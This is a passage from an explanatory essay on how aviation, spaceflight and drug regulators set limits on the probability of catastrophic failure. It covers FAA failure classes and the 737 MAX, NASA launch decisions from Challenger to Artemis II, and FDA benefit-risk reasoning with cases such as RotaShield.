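Less severe failures may happen more often. The circular pairs each class with a range of probabilities, whose upper ends are as follows.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
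| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The word "about" in the standard gives manufacturers some leeway. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept an estimate up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes of failure.

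If a fault matters only during landing, the FAA applies the limit per flight rather than per hour. Averaging the fault's probability over a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times safer.

### Single failures and shared causes

Under a separate requirement, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. If one valve could bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer cannot get the design certified by showing that the valve fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss them, but it does not allow manufacturers to use probability calculations to justify the exception. Other rules cover a few hazards that designers cannot handle this way, such as bursting engine rotors.

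This requirement protects passengers when a failure rate is wrong. Unlike the NRC in Part 53, the FAA kept it in its 2024 rule.

Designers use redundancy to meet the standard. Suppose two computers can each control an aircraft's tail, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the one-in-a-billion limit.

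Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures come from something that also disables the other, such as a power surge or a leak in the bay they share. The chance of losing both this way is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit and 1,000 times the figure for independent failures. Using better computers or adding more of them does not solve this problem.

| Design | Independent failures | Shared cause | Approximate total |
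|---|---|---|---|
| Two computers | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Two computers, each ten times more reliable | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Three of the original computers | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

To meet the limit with the original pair of computers, the designer would have to reduce the shared fraction from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, for example by separating the wiring and power supplies and using different hardware. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. A design in which one cause could disable both computers therefore violates the single-failure rule as well as the numerical limit.

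Redundancy also fails if the backup stops working and nobody notices. If the second computer is only a backup and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed reaches 1% just before each check. The 2024 rule adds limits for catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The manufacturer must also show that further protection is impractical. The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies, so in this example mechanics would have to check the backup about every ten hours.

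### Software and pilots

Certifiers do not give software a failure probability. A mechanical part wears out or breaks at a rate engineers can measure, but a software error is present in every copy from the first flight and causes the same fault whenever the triggering conditions occur. Two computers running the same program can therefore fail together. Testing every possible state of a complex system is usually impossible, and ordinary testing cannot establish failure rates as low as the standard requires, for reasons given in the later section on software.

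The FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in a system's requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the process must be. The industry standard for software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Level A testing must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can independently change that decision's outcome. An assurance level describes how carefully a team worked but does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

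The FAA does not assign a probability to pilots' mistakes either, because it considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews will make errors. The manufacturer can assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognizable and the response does not overload them. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, include an estimate of operator error in their event trees. The FAA's approach avoids a made-up number, but it can mean assuming that pilots will always cope when the underlying judgment is only that they probably will.

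### How the 737 MAX passed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its nose and the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

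Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The rules allow a major failure to result from a single fault and to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. In choosing this class, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't.

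Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

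Boeing also did not redo its hazard assessment of single and multiple failures when, during flight testing, it increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to a Boeing presentation that the committee obtained, engineers had identified false sensor readings as a hazard but left them out of that assessment. They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. Boeing removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so crews who were supposed to counteract the system did not know it existed.

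In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that none of this had broken the certification rules, and a draft FAA review reached the same conclusion two months later. The MCAS software had mostly done what Boeing specified. The errors were in the requirements and the severity class, and because Boeing had chosen too low a class, the strictest safeguards did not apply.

### The decision to keep flying

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 after it took off from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer.

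In a risk analysis completed on December 3, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Even so, the agency projected that if nobody fixed MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people.

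Whether the activation rate met the standard depended on the severity class. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, the 15 projected crashes imply about 1,500 unintended activations. At 3,000 flight hours per aircraft per year, that is about 3.5 activations per million hours. This rate is within the limit of ten per million for a major failure, but about 3,500 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Even with 99% of crews recovering, the projected crash rate was about 35 times the catastrophic limit.

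The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019, and Aerospace America reported that the agency had considered the emergency directive sufficient in the meantime. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, later defended the decision. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee, "Pilots are part of the system." An FAA spokesman said such analyses tend to overstate risk because they are conservative, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

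Boeing officials made a similar case to American Airlines pilots that November. They said MCAS had no single point of failure because a trained pilot served as the backup, and that the procedure for a runaway stabilizer was the same whatever the cause. They expected to finish the software fix in about six weeks. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, reasoning that unnecessary information might confuse pilots.

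The decision looks more defensible over a few months than over 30 years. At the projected rate, about 400 aircraft flying until July 2019 would have had roughly a 2% chance of another crash. But that estimate assumed that 99% of crews would recover. If one crew in ten failed, the chance would be about 20%. The evidence available at the time did not support much confidence in the 99% figure. Of the two crews known to have met the problem in service, one had crashed. The other had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and recovered with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The directive probably improved the odds of recovery, but nobody had shown that it raised them to 99%.

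### The second crash and the reforms

On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, again because of a false sensor reading. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the directive instructed, but could not move the stabilizer by hand at the aircraft's high speed. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

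China, Britain, France, Germany and other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. Their regulators treated a second crash of a new type in less than five months as enough reason to stop flights until they knew more. The FAA said it had no data that justified a grounding, then ordered one on March 13 after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents.

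By then Boeing had delivered 387 of the aircraft. Even if all of them had flown 3,000 hours a year since the first entered service in May 2017, the crash rate would have been about one per million flight hours, which is about 1,000 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The true rate was higher because Boeing delivered most of the aircraft after that date, so they flew fewer hours.

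The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. Crews must train for the failure in a simulator. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened FAA oversight of the Boeing employees who do certification work for the agency. The act also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

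Following that law, the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the circular, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognize a warning and can act in time, and should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also extended an existing requirement to aircraft manufacturers, who must now have a formal system to find and manage hazards. The new limits on hidden failures date back to an advisory group's 2010 recommendations.

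These changes directly address the assumptions behind MCAS. But classifying a failure's severity still takes judgment, and a manufacturer that wrongly classifies a catastrophic failure as major can still avoid the single-failure rule. The reforms mainly give the FAA a better chance of noticing such an error.

### Comparing the standard with the accident record

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. IATA (2026) put the average for 2021–2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

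If an average flight lasts about two hours, the recent rate is one fatal accident per 11 million flight hours, or 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This rate covers accidents from every cause, yet it is slightly below the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. That limit is a fairer comparison than the one-in-a-billion figure, which applies to a single failure condition and is about 90 times lower than the accident rate. Fatal accidents are also about a tenth as frequent as severe accidents were in the original British estimate, although "fatal" and "severe" are defined differently.

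System failures caused only some of these accidents. One of the deadliest in 2025, for example, was a collision between a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter near Washington. The total from system failures therefore appears to be within the limit set for Concorde. The FAA says it kept the old figures because of the good service record. It credits that record to the whole approach to design, however, and says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

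The figures also apply only to aircraft built and maintained according to the approved design, so they don't cover mistakes by factories or mechanics. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

A good overall safety record also cannot confirm the estimate for any one failure condition. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion flight hours without that failure. The world's airliners together would need about 39 years to fly that many hours, and many failure conditions are specific to a single aircraft type.

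## How does NASA decide whether a crewed mission is safe enough to fly?

NASA, the US space agency, decides separately on every crewed mission, whereas aviation regulators approve a design once. NASA tries to avoid the catastrophe of *loss of crew*, meaning the death or permanent disability of at least one astronaut. When it approves a spacecraft, it applies a limit to the estimated probability of loss of crew. The decision to launch comes later, at a *flight readiness review*, a meeting where officials hear the evidence and formally accept the remaining risk.

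### The flight readiness review

Two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, have built spacecraft to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) requires two reviews before each mission. The manager of the Commercial Crew Program, which buys the flights, chairs the first. The company presents its evidence that the spacecraft is ready, lists unfinished work and describes the remaining risks it wants NASA to accept. NASA's program engineers and *technical authorities* then report on past malfunctions and unmet requirements. The technical authorities are specialists in engineering, safety and medicine who report to managers outside the program. The flight operations directorate represents the astronauts.

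The head of NASA's space operations chairs the second review, where NASA and the company formally accept the risk. The board includes NASA's chief engineer, its chief safety and medical officers, the directors of three NASA centers and a manager from the company. The chair polls the members and must consider their answers but does not have to follow the majority. NASA holds similar reviews before a crew returns to Earth.

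A board member who disagrees with the decision can support it anyway or raise a *formal dissent*. Anyone else in the program can also dissent. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organization then present the agreed facts and both positions to higher management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

A dissent can force a more senior official to decide, but it does not stop a launch. In June 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted "no go" on a shuttle flight because foam might break off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. O'Connor told reporters he wanted the Administrator, Michael Griffin, to decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin chose to fly, and the shuttle returned safely. Neither official had appealed, because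 the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

### The loss-of-crew limits

The agendas for these reviews do not require a loss-of-crew probability. NASA uses that figure mainly when it certifies a new spacecraft. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX set a limit of 1 in 270 per mission, or 0.37%. Analysts calculate the probability with a probabilistic risk assessment, the method used for reactors. The risk of a space debris strike had the largest effect on the result.

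GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) that NASA officials planned to apply different risk limits to the same spacecraft. The program office would use 1 in 270 and an old model of space debris. The program's chief safety officer would use 1 in 200 and a newer model that made any limit harder to meet. The agency's final certification review would use 1 in 150 and the newer model, but would also count the risk reduction from inspecting the docked spacecraft with the station's cameras. A spacecraft could therefore pass one test and fail another, and GAO warned that NASA might never clearly record how much risk it was accepting.

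Officials also disagreed about what the number was for. The program manager thought it was most useful as a design tool, and it did lead both companies to add debris shielding. Under a stricter 2011 safety memo, a risk above 1 in 150 would trigger a review of whether to end the program. NASA eventually judged both spacecraft against a limit of 1 in 270 and, according to GAO, recorded that Boeing met it in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

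NASA accepts more risk for Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. For the first two landings, the limit on the chance of losing the crew is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). The inspector general put the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the shuttle's actual record at about 1 in 70.

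| Chance of losing a crew per mission | What the figure is | Chance of at least one loss in ten missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 | Contract limit for station flights | 3.6% |
| 1 in 150 | Limit in the 2011 safety memo | 6.5% |
| 1 in 70 | Shuttle's record | 13% |
| 1 in 30 | Limit for the first two Artemis landings | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | Estimate for Apollo | 65% |

All of these risks would be intolerable for an airline. Astronauts, however, are volunteers who know the dangers, and based on Starr's comparison of voluntary and imposed risks, the limit for them would be much higher than for airline passengers or people living near a reactor.

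### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also cited a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. The officer thought that special care might reduce the rate to just below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

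The shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but that was too few flights to settle the dispute. By the rule of three, they excluded only risks above about 12% per flight.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, objected to the launch the evening before. The forecast was for freezing weather, and cold rubber stiffens and takes longer to seal a gap. In the coldest previous launch, the joints had been at 53°F and hot gas had leaked past a seal. The engineers advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. NASA managers questioned their evidence, partly because a seal had also been damaged at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then asked to confer privately, and during that discussion one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, and the most senior launch officials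 never heard about the objection.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They didn't have enough evidence to prove either, so under the usual standard their doubts would have been enough to postpone the launch.

A fuller set of data would have strengthened the engineers' case. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damaged O-rings in those joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated in 1989 that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, and that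 waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. When critics later faulted the engineers' charts, Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night.

### Normalization of deviance

NASA had known about O-ring damage since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the seals at all. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that it was limited and that a second seal was a backup, and recommended flying again. When later flights returned with worse damage, they repeated the process and accepted a wider range of damage as normal.

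The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each safe return became a reason to accept the anomaly on the next flight, even though its cause remained. Vaughan argued that the people involved followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, rather than knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. Later laboratory studies of near misses also found that people can take a lucky escape as evidence of safety.

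Feynman criticized the reasoning behind NASA's decisions to fly. When a seal eroded a third of the way through, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand what was happening.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's explanation put too much weight on culture and too little on power. He argued that managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who knew better. The record partly supports him. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in a July 1985 memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan attributed even the final decision to launch to NASA's culture, where objections needed numerical proof that the engineers could not supply. Her account explains well how the seals passed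 one review after another, but Perrow's seems to better explain the night before the launch, when the engineers who knew the seals best asked for a delay and their managers overruled them.

The concept is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. NASA flew with many known anomalies that never caused a disaster, and repeated experience can show that a flaw is harmless. To tell harmless flaws from dangerous ones, engineers need to know why a flaw occurs and what keeps it from getting worse.

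NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a similar history. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece hit Columbia's wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing seven people. Investigators concluded that, once again, engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

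The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle program, so that schedules and budgets would not influence safety judgments. NASA did not fully separate technical authority from program management in the Commercial Crew Program. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office found that the same person served as the program's safety manager and its technical authority for safety.

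### The shuttle's risk in hindsight

Near the end of the shuttle program in 2011, NASA analysts estimated how dangerous the earlier flights had been. They started with a detailed risk model of the current shuttle and added back hazards that redesigns had removed. They estimated that the risk of losing the crew was about 1 in 10 on early flights and 1 in 90 on the last ones. By that reckoning, the managers' figure before Challenger was too low by a factor of about 10,000, and even the engineers' was too low by a factor of ten.

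The reconstruction is not an independent test, because the analysts already knew which parts had failed. It may also be somewhat pessimistic, since at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance that all 24 flights would be safe was only 8%. But the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is not credible. The shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure, and 39% at 1 in 100.

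The early estimates were wrong mostly because they omitted or underestimated hazards that engineers had not yet found or fixed. Any new spacecraft may have similar hazards, so a low risk estimate deserves less trust before its first flights than after many.

### Bringing Starliner home empty

Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Ground tests before the 2019 flight had also indicated that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. NASA accepted this risk for the first crewed flight without resolving the problem, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the space station. Starliner could no longer move forward, and it could dock only after four of the thrusters were working again.

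NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should return in Starliner. The spacecraft was leaking helium, which pressurizes its propulsion system, but NASA calculated that it had enough for 70 hours of flight and needed only seven. However, engineers could not reliably predict how the thrusters would perform on the way home. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but nobody could inspect the thrusters in orbit.

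Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew back safely, while many NASA engineers were not convinced. People who attended the meetings later described yelling and distrust. Some felt NASA had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

On August 24, 2024, NASA decided to return Starliner to Earth without its crew. Wilmore and Williams came back in a SpaceX capsule nine months after their launch (Michigan Public, 2026). The delay also carried risks, but NASA had another spacecraft with a good record, so it did not have to risk the crew's lives on an uncertain prediction.

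Starliner's safe landing that September doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. A thruster in the crew module failed during the return, leaving only one that could control the capsule in a particular direction. NASA's investigators later concluded that losing that one as well would have killed any crew aboard.

In a report published in February 2026, the investigators blamed management as well as hardware. They found that NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely early in the program, that Boeing had done poor systems engineering, and that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two working spacecraft. Schedule pressure was almost constant, with the program spending 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. Nobody was hurt, but NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the potential for a significant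 accident (NASA, 2026).

Boeing's risk estimate met the 1 in 270 limit four months before Starliner's first flight, but the thruster problems persisted for almost five years afterward.

### Flying Artemis II with a known heat shield problem

Orion, the capsule for the Artemis missions, flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022 on a test called Artemis I. NASA had estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing it. Orion returned safely, but charred pieces of its heat shield had broken away. Engineers also found melted bolts and 24 power disruptions, according to *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

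NASA spent more than a year investigating the heat shield. Engineers concluded that parts of it were not porous enough to release the gas that formed inside as the material heated, and the trapped gas cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the flight path had made this worse. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again to lose speed, and then made its final descent. For Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, NASA kept a similar heat shield and chose a steeper return path to avoid the same heating. It also modified the bolts and added thermal protection around them.

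Several former astronauts and engineers outside NASA thought that changing the path was not enough. Charles Camarda, one of the former astronauts, argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, called the heat shield "deviant" but accepted NASA's case for flying, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. An independent review team also accepted NASA's case. Its leader, Paul Hill, had expected to reject the plan but found the explanation convincing, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*.

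The flight readiness review ended on March 12, 2026, with no dissent. This is weaker evidence than Hill's change of mind, because the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had also heard no dissent.

John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, declined to give a probability of losing the crew. Wattles, in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, quotes him as unsure what such figures "mean in reality". He suggested only that the odds of something not going to plan with the rocket were probably worse than 1 in 50 but better than 1 in 2. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II's Launch Around The Moon* (2026) reported that NASA had estimates for individual parts and systems but thought one previous flight of the rocket was too little data for a realistic overall figure. The shuttle's history supports that caution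 about false precision. But without a published range, nobody outside NASA could compare the risk with the limits for other missions.

NASA had a better reason to trust Orion's heat shield than Starliner's thrusters, because engineers could test their explanation for the shield's cracking on the ground and change the conditions that caused it. The consequences of delay also differed, since replacing Orion's heat shield would have held up the whole mission, while Starliner's crew could wait for another spacecraft.

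Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026 and returned all four astronauts safely. In its first inspections, NASA found that the heat shield had lost much less charred material than on Artemis I, in line with the ground tests. By itself, one safe flight only rules out a failure rate above 95%. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence because engineers had predicted before the flight that there would be less damage. It supports their explanation of the cracking but provides little evidence about the risk from the rocket or Orion's other systems.

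## How are medicines approved when a rare fatal side effect cannot be ruled out?

A new medicine may reach millions of people. In this section, a catastrophe is a reaction that kills the patient, and its probability is measured per patient treated. The main drug regulators assess whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a defined group of patients. They set no general limit on how likely a fatal reaction may be.

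### Weighing benefit against harm

US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective for its labeled use. Because every drug can cause harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks (*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, 2023).

A fixed limit on the risk of fatal side effects that is strict enough to stop a harmful vaccine could also stop a cancer drug that saves many lives. Suppose each product kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it. The drug cuts the share of patients who die of their cancer within a year from 40% to 30%, so among 10,000 patients it prevents 1,000 deaths and causes ten. The vaccine protects against an infection that kills one healthy person in 100,000, so among 100,000 people it prevents at most one death and causes 100.

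The objection that a large enough benefit could justify any risk is weaker for most medicines, because the person who takes the risk is also the one who may benefit. Opioid painkillers are one exception, and the FDA counts the harm they do to people who misuse them as well as their effects on patients.

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to use a structured framework for these decisions. Reviewers fill in a table with four rows.

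| Row | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How severe the disease is, how it progresses and how it affects patients' lives |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, what harm they do and which patients they fail |
| Benefit | How large and lasting the effect is, and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | How severe, likely and reversible each harm is, how sure they are that the drug causes it, and whether doctors can predict or prevent it |

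For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion. The framework has no formula for combining the rows, so two reviewers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about approval.

The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk when safer treatments exist or when the people taking a medicine are healthy. It accepts more risk and more uncertainty for serious diseases with no good treatment. It weighs benefits and risks across the whole patient population, so it may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly choose to take. If reviewers can identify a smaller group for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, they can approve the drug for that group alone.

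### What 1,500 patients can show

In 1994, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. Their guideline, which the FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), calls for about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 treated for a year.

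If none of 1,500 trial patients has a fatal reaction, the rule of three excludes only a risk above 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. The table shows how often a trial program of that size would miss a fatal reaction, and how many deaths the reaction would cause if a million people later took the drug.

| True risk of a fatal reaction | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Expected deaths among a million patients |
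|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 10 |

A company would need to test a drug on about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000. The regulators stated that they did not expect trials to characterize harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000. Reactions that take a year to develop are even harder to detect. If none of the 100 patients treated for that long has such a reaction, this excludes only risks above 3%.

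These figures assume that doctors would recognize a case when they saw one. If the harm is also common among people who do not take the drug, a trial must compare patients who take it with patients who don't, and it needs far more of them. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and 1.1% have one with it, an extra 1 in 1,000. A trial would need about 163,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

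The guideline allows exceptions. Companies may need more patients if the benefit is small, if the drug prevents disease in healthy people, or if similar drugs have caused a particular serious harm. They may need fewer if the disease is rare.

### Predicting liver failure from milder injury

Analysts can sometimes estimate how often a rare fatal reaction will occur from the rate of a more common, milder one. The best-known method is *Hy's law*, named after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman. He observed that about 10% of patients who became jaundiced after a drug injured their liver cells died.

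Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood. This is common and often harmless because the liver has a large reserve capacity. Bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, builds up when the liver has lost too much function to clear it. The FDA's 2009 guidance on liver injury defines a Hy's law case as a patient whose enzymes reach at least three times the upper limit of normal and whose bilirubin exceeds twice that limit, with no other explanation such as a blocked bile duct or viral hepatitis. The FDA considers one such case in a trial program worrying and two highly predictive that the drug will cause severe liver injury in wider use.

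A rough estimate of a drug's rate of liver failure is one-tenth of the rate at which it causes a combined rise in liver enzymes and bilirubin. In long-term trials of ximelagatran, a blood thinner, 37 of 6,948 patients who took the drug had this combined rise, compared with five of 6,230 patients given other treatment. If the drug caused nearly all of the 37 cases, the expected rate of liver failure was about 1 in 2,000. The FDA refused to approve it in 2004. AstraZeneca withdrew it from other countries in 2006, when a trial patient developed serious liver injury after treatment had ended.

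The FDA approved troglitazone, a diabetes drug, in 1997 despite a similar warning. Two of the 2,510 patients in its trials had become jaundiced, which suggested that about 1 in 12,500 patients would develop liver failure. The drug caused dozens of deaths, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2000, once two related drugs appeared to be safer for the liver.

Hy's law lets a trial detect a risk of liver failure about ten times smaller than it could by counting liver failures alone. If none of 1,500 patients is a Hy's law case, the rate of such cases is probably below 1 in 500, and the rate of liver failure is probably below about 1 in 5,000. But the factor of ten is only a rough average from past drugs, and most other fatal reactions have no early sign as well understood.

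### RotaShield and the trials that followed

RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials before its approval in August 1998, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants given a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would occur in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time, so the trials gave no clear evidence of harm. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed the condition on the label, and federal health officials watched for cases.

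By July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending use of the vaccine. Wyeth withdrew it in October. Experts later agreed on an estimated risk of about 1 in 10,000 infants.

Doctors can usually treat the condition if they find it early. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, vaccinating all 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases. Rotavirus was hospitalizing more than 50,000 American children a year and killing between 20 and 60. Counting cases alone, the vaccine might well have prevented more harm than it caused. Its withdrawal fits the lower tolerance for harm to healthy people, and officials could not be sure in 1999 that the risk was as low as 1 in 10,000.

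In poor countries the case for the vaccine was much stronger. Rotavirus killed roughly 440,000 young children a year worldwide, or about one in 300. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine's risk of 1 in 10,000 would have been about 30 times smaller. But few governments wanted to give their children a vaccine that the United States had rejected, and the next rotavirus vaccines arrived about seven years later.

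Merck tested RotaShield's successor, RotaTeq, in about 68,000 infants, and GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix in more than 63,000. Half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, so a risk as high as RotaShield's would have caused about three extra cases of intussusception per trial. Neither trial found a clear increase. There were six cases among RotaTeq recipients and five in the placebo group, and six among Rotarix recipients and seven in the placebo group.

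Later monitoring found that both vaccines probably cause intussusception in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 US infants. Regulators kept them on the market. By then they had good evidence that the vaccines were preventing far more hospital stays than they caused.

### Natalizumab's return

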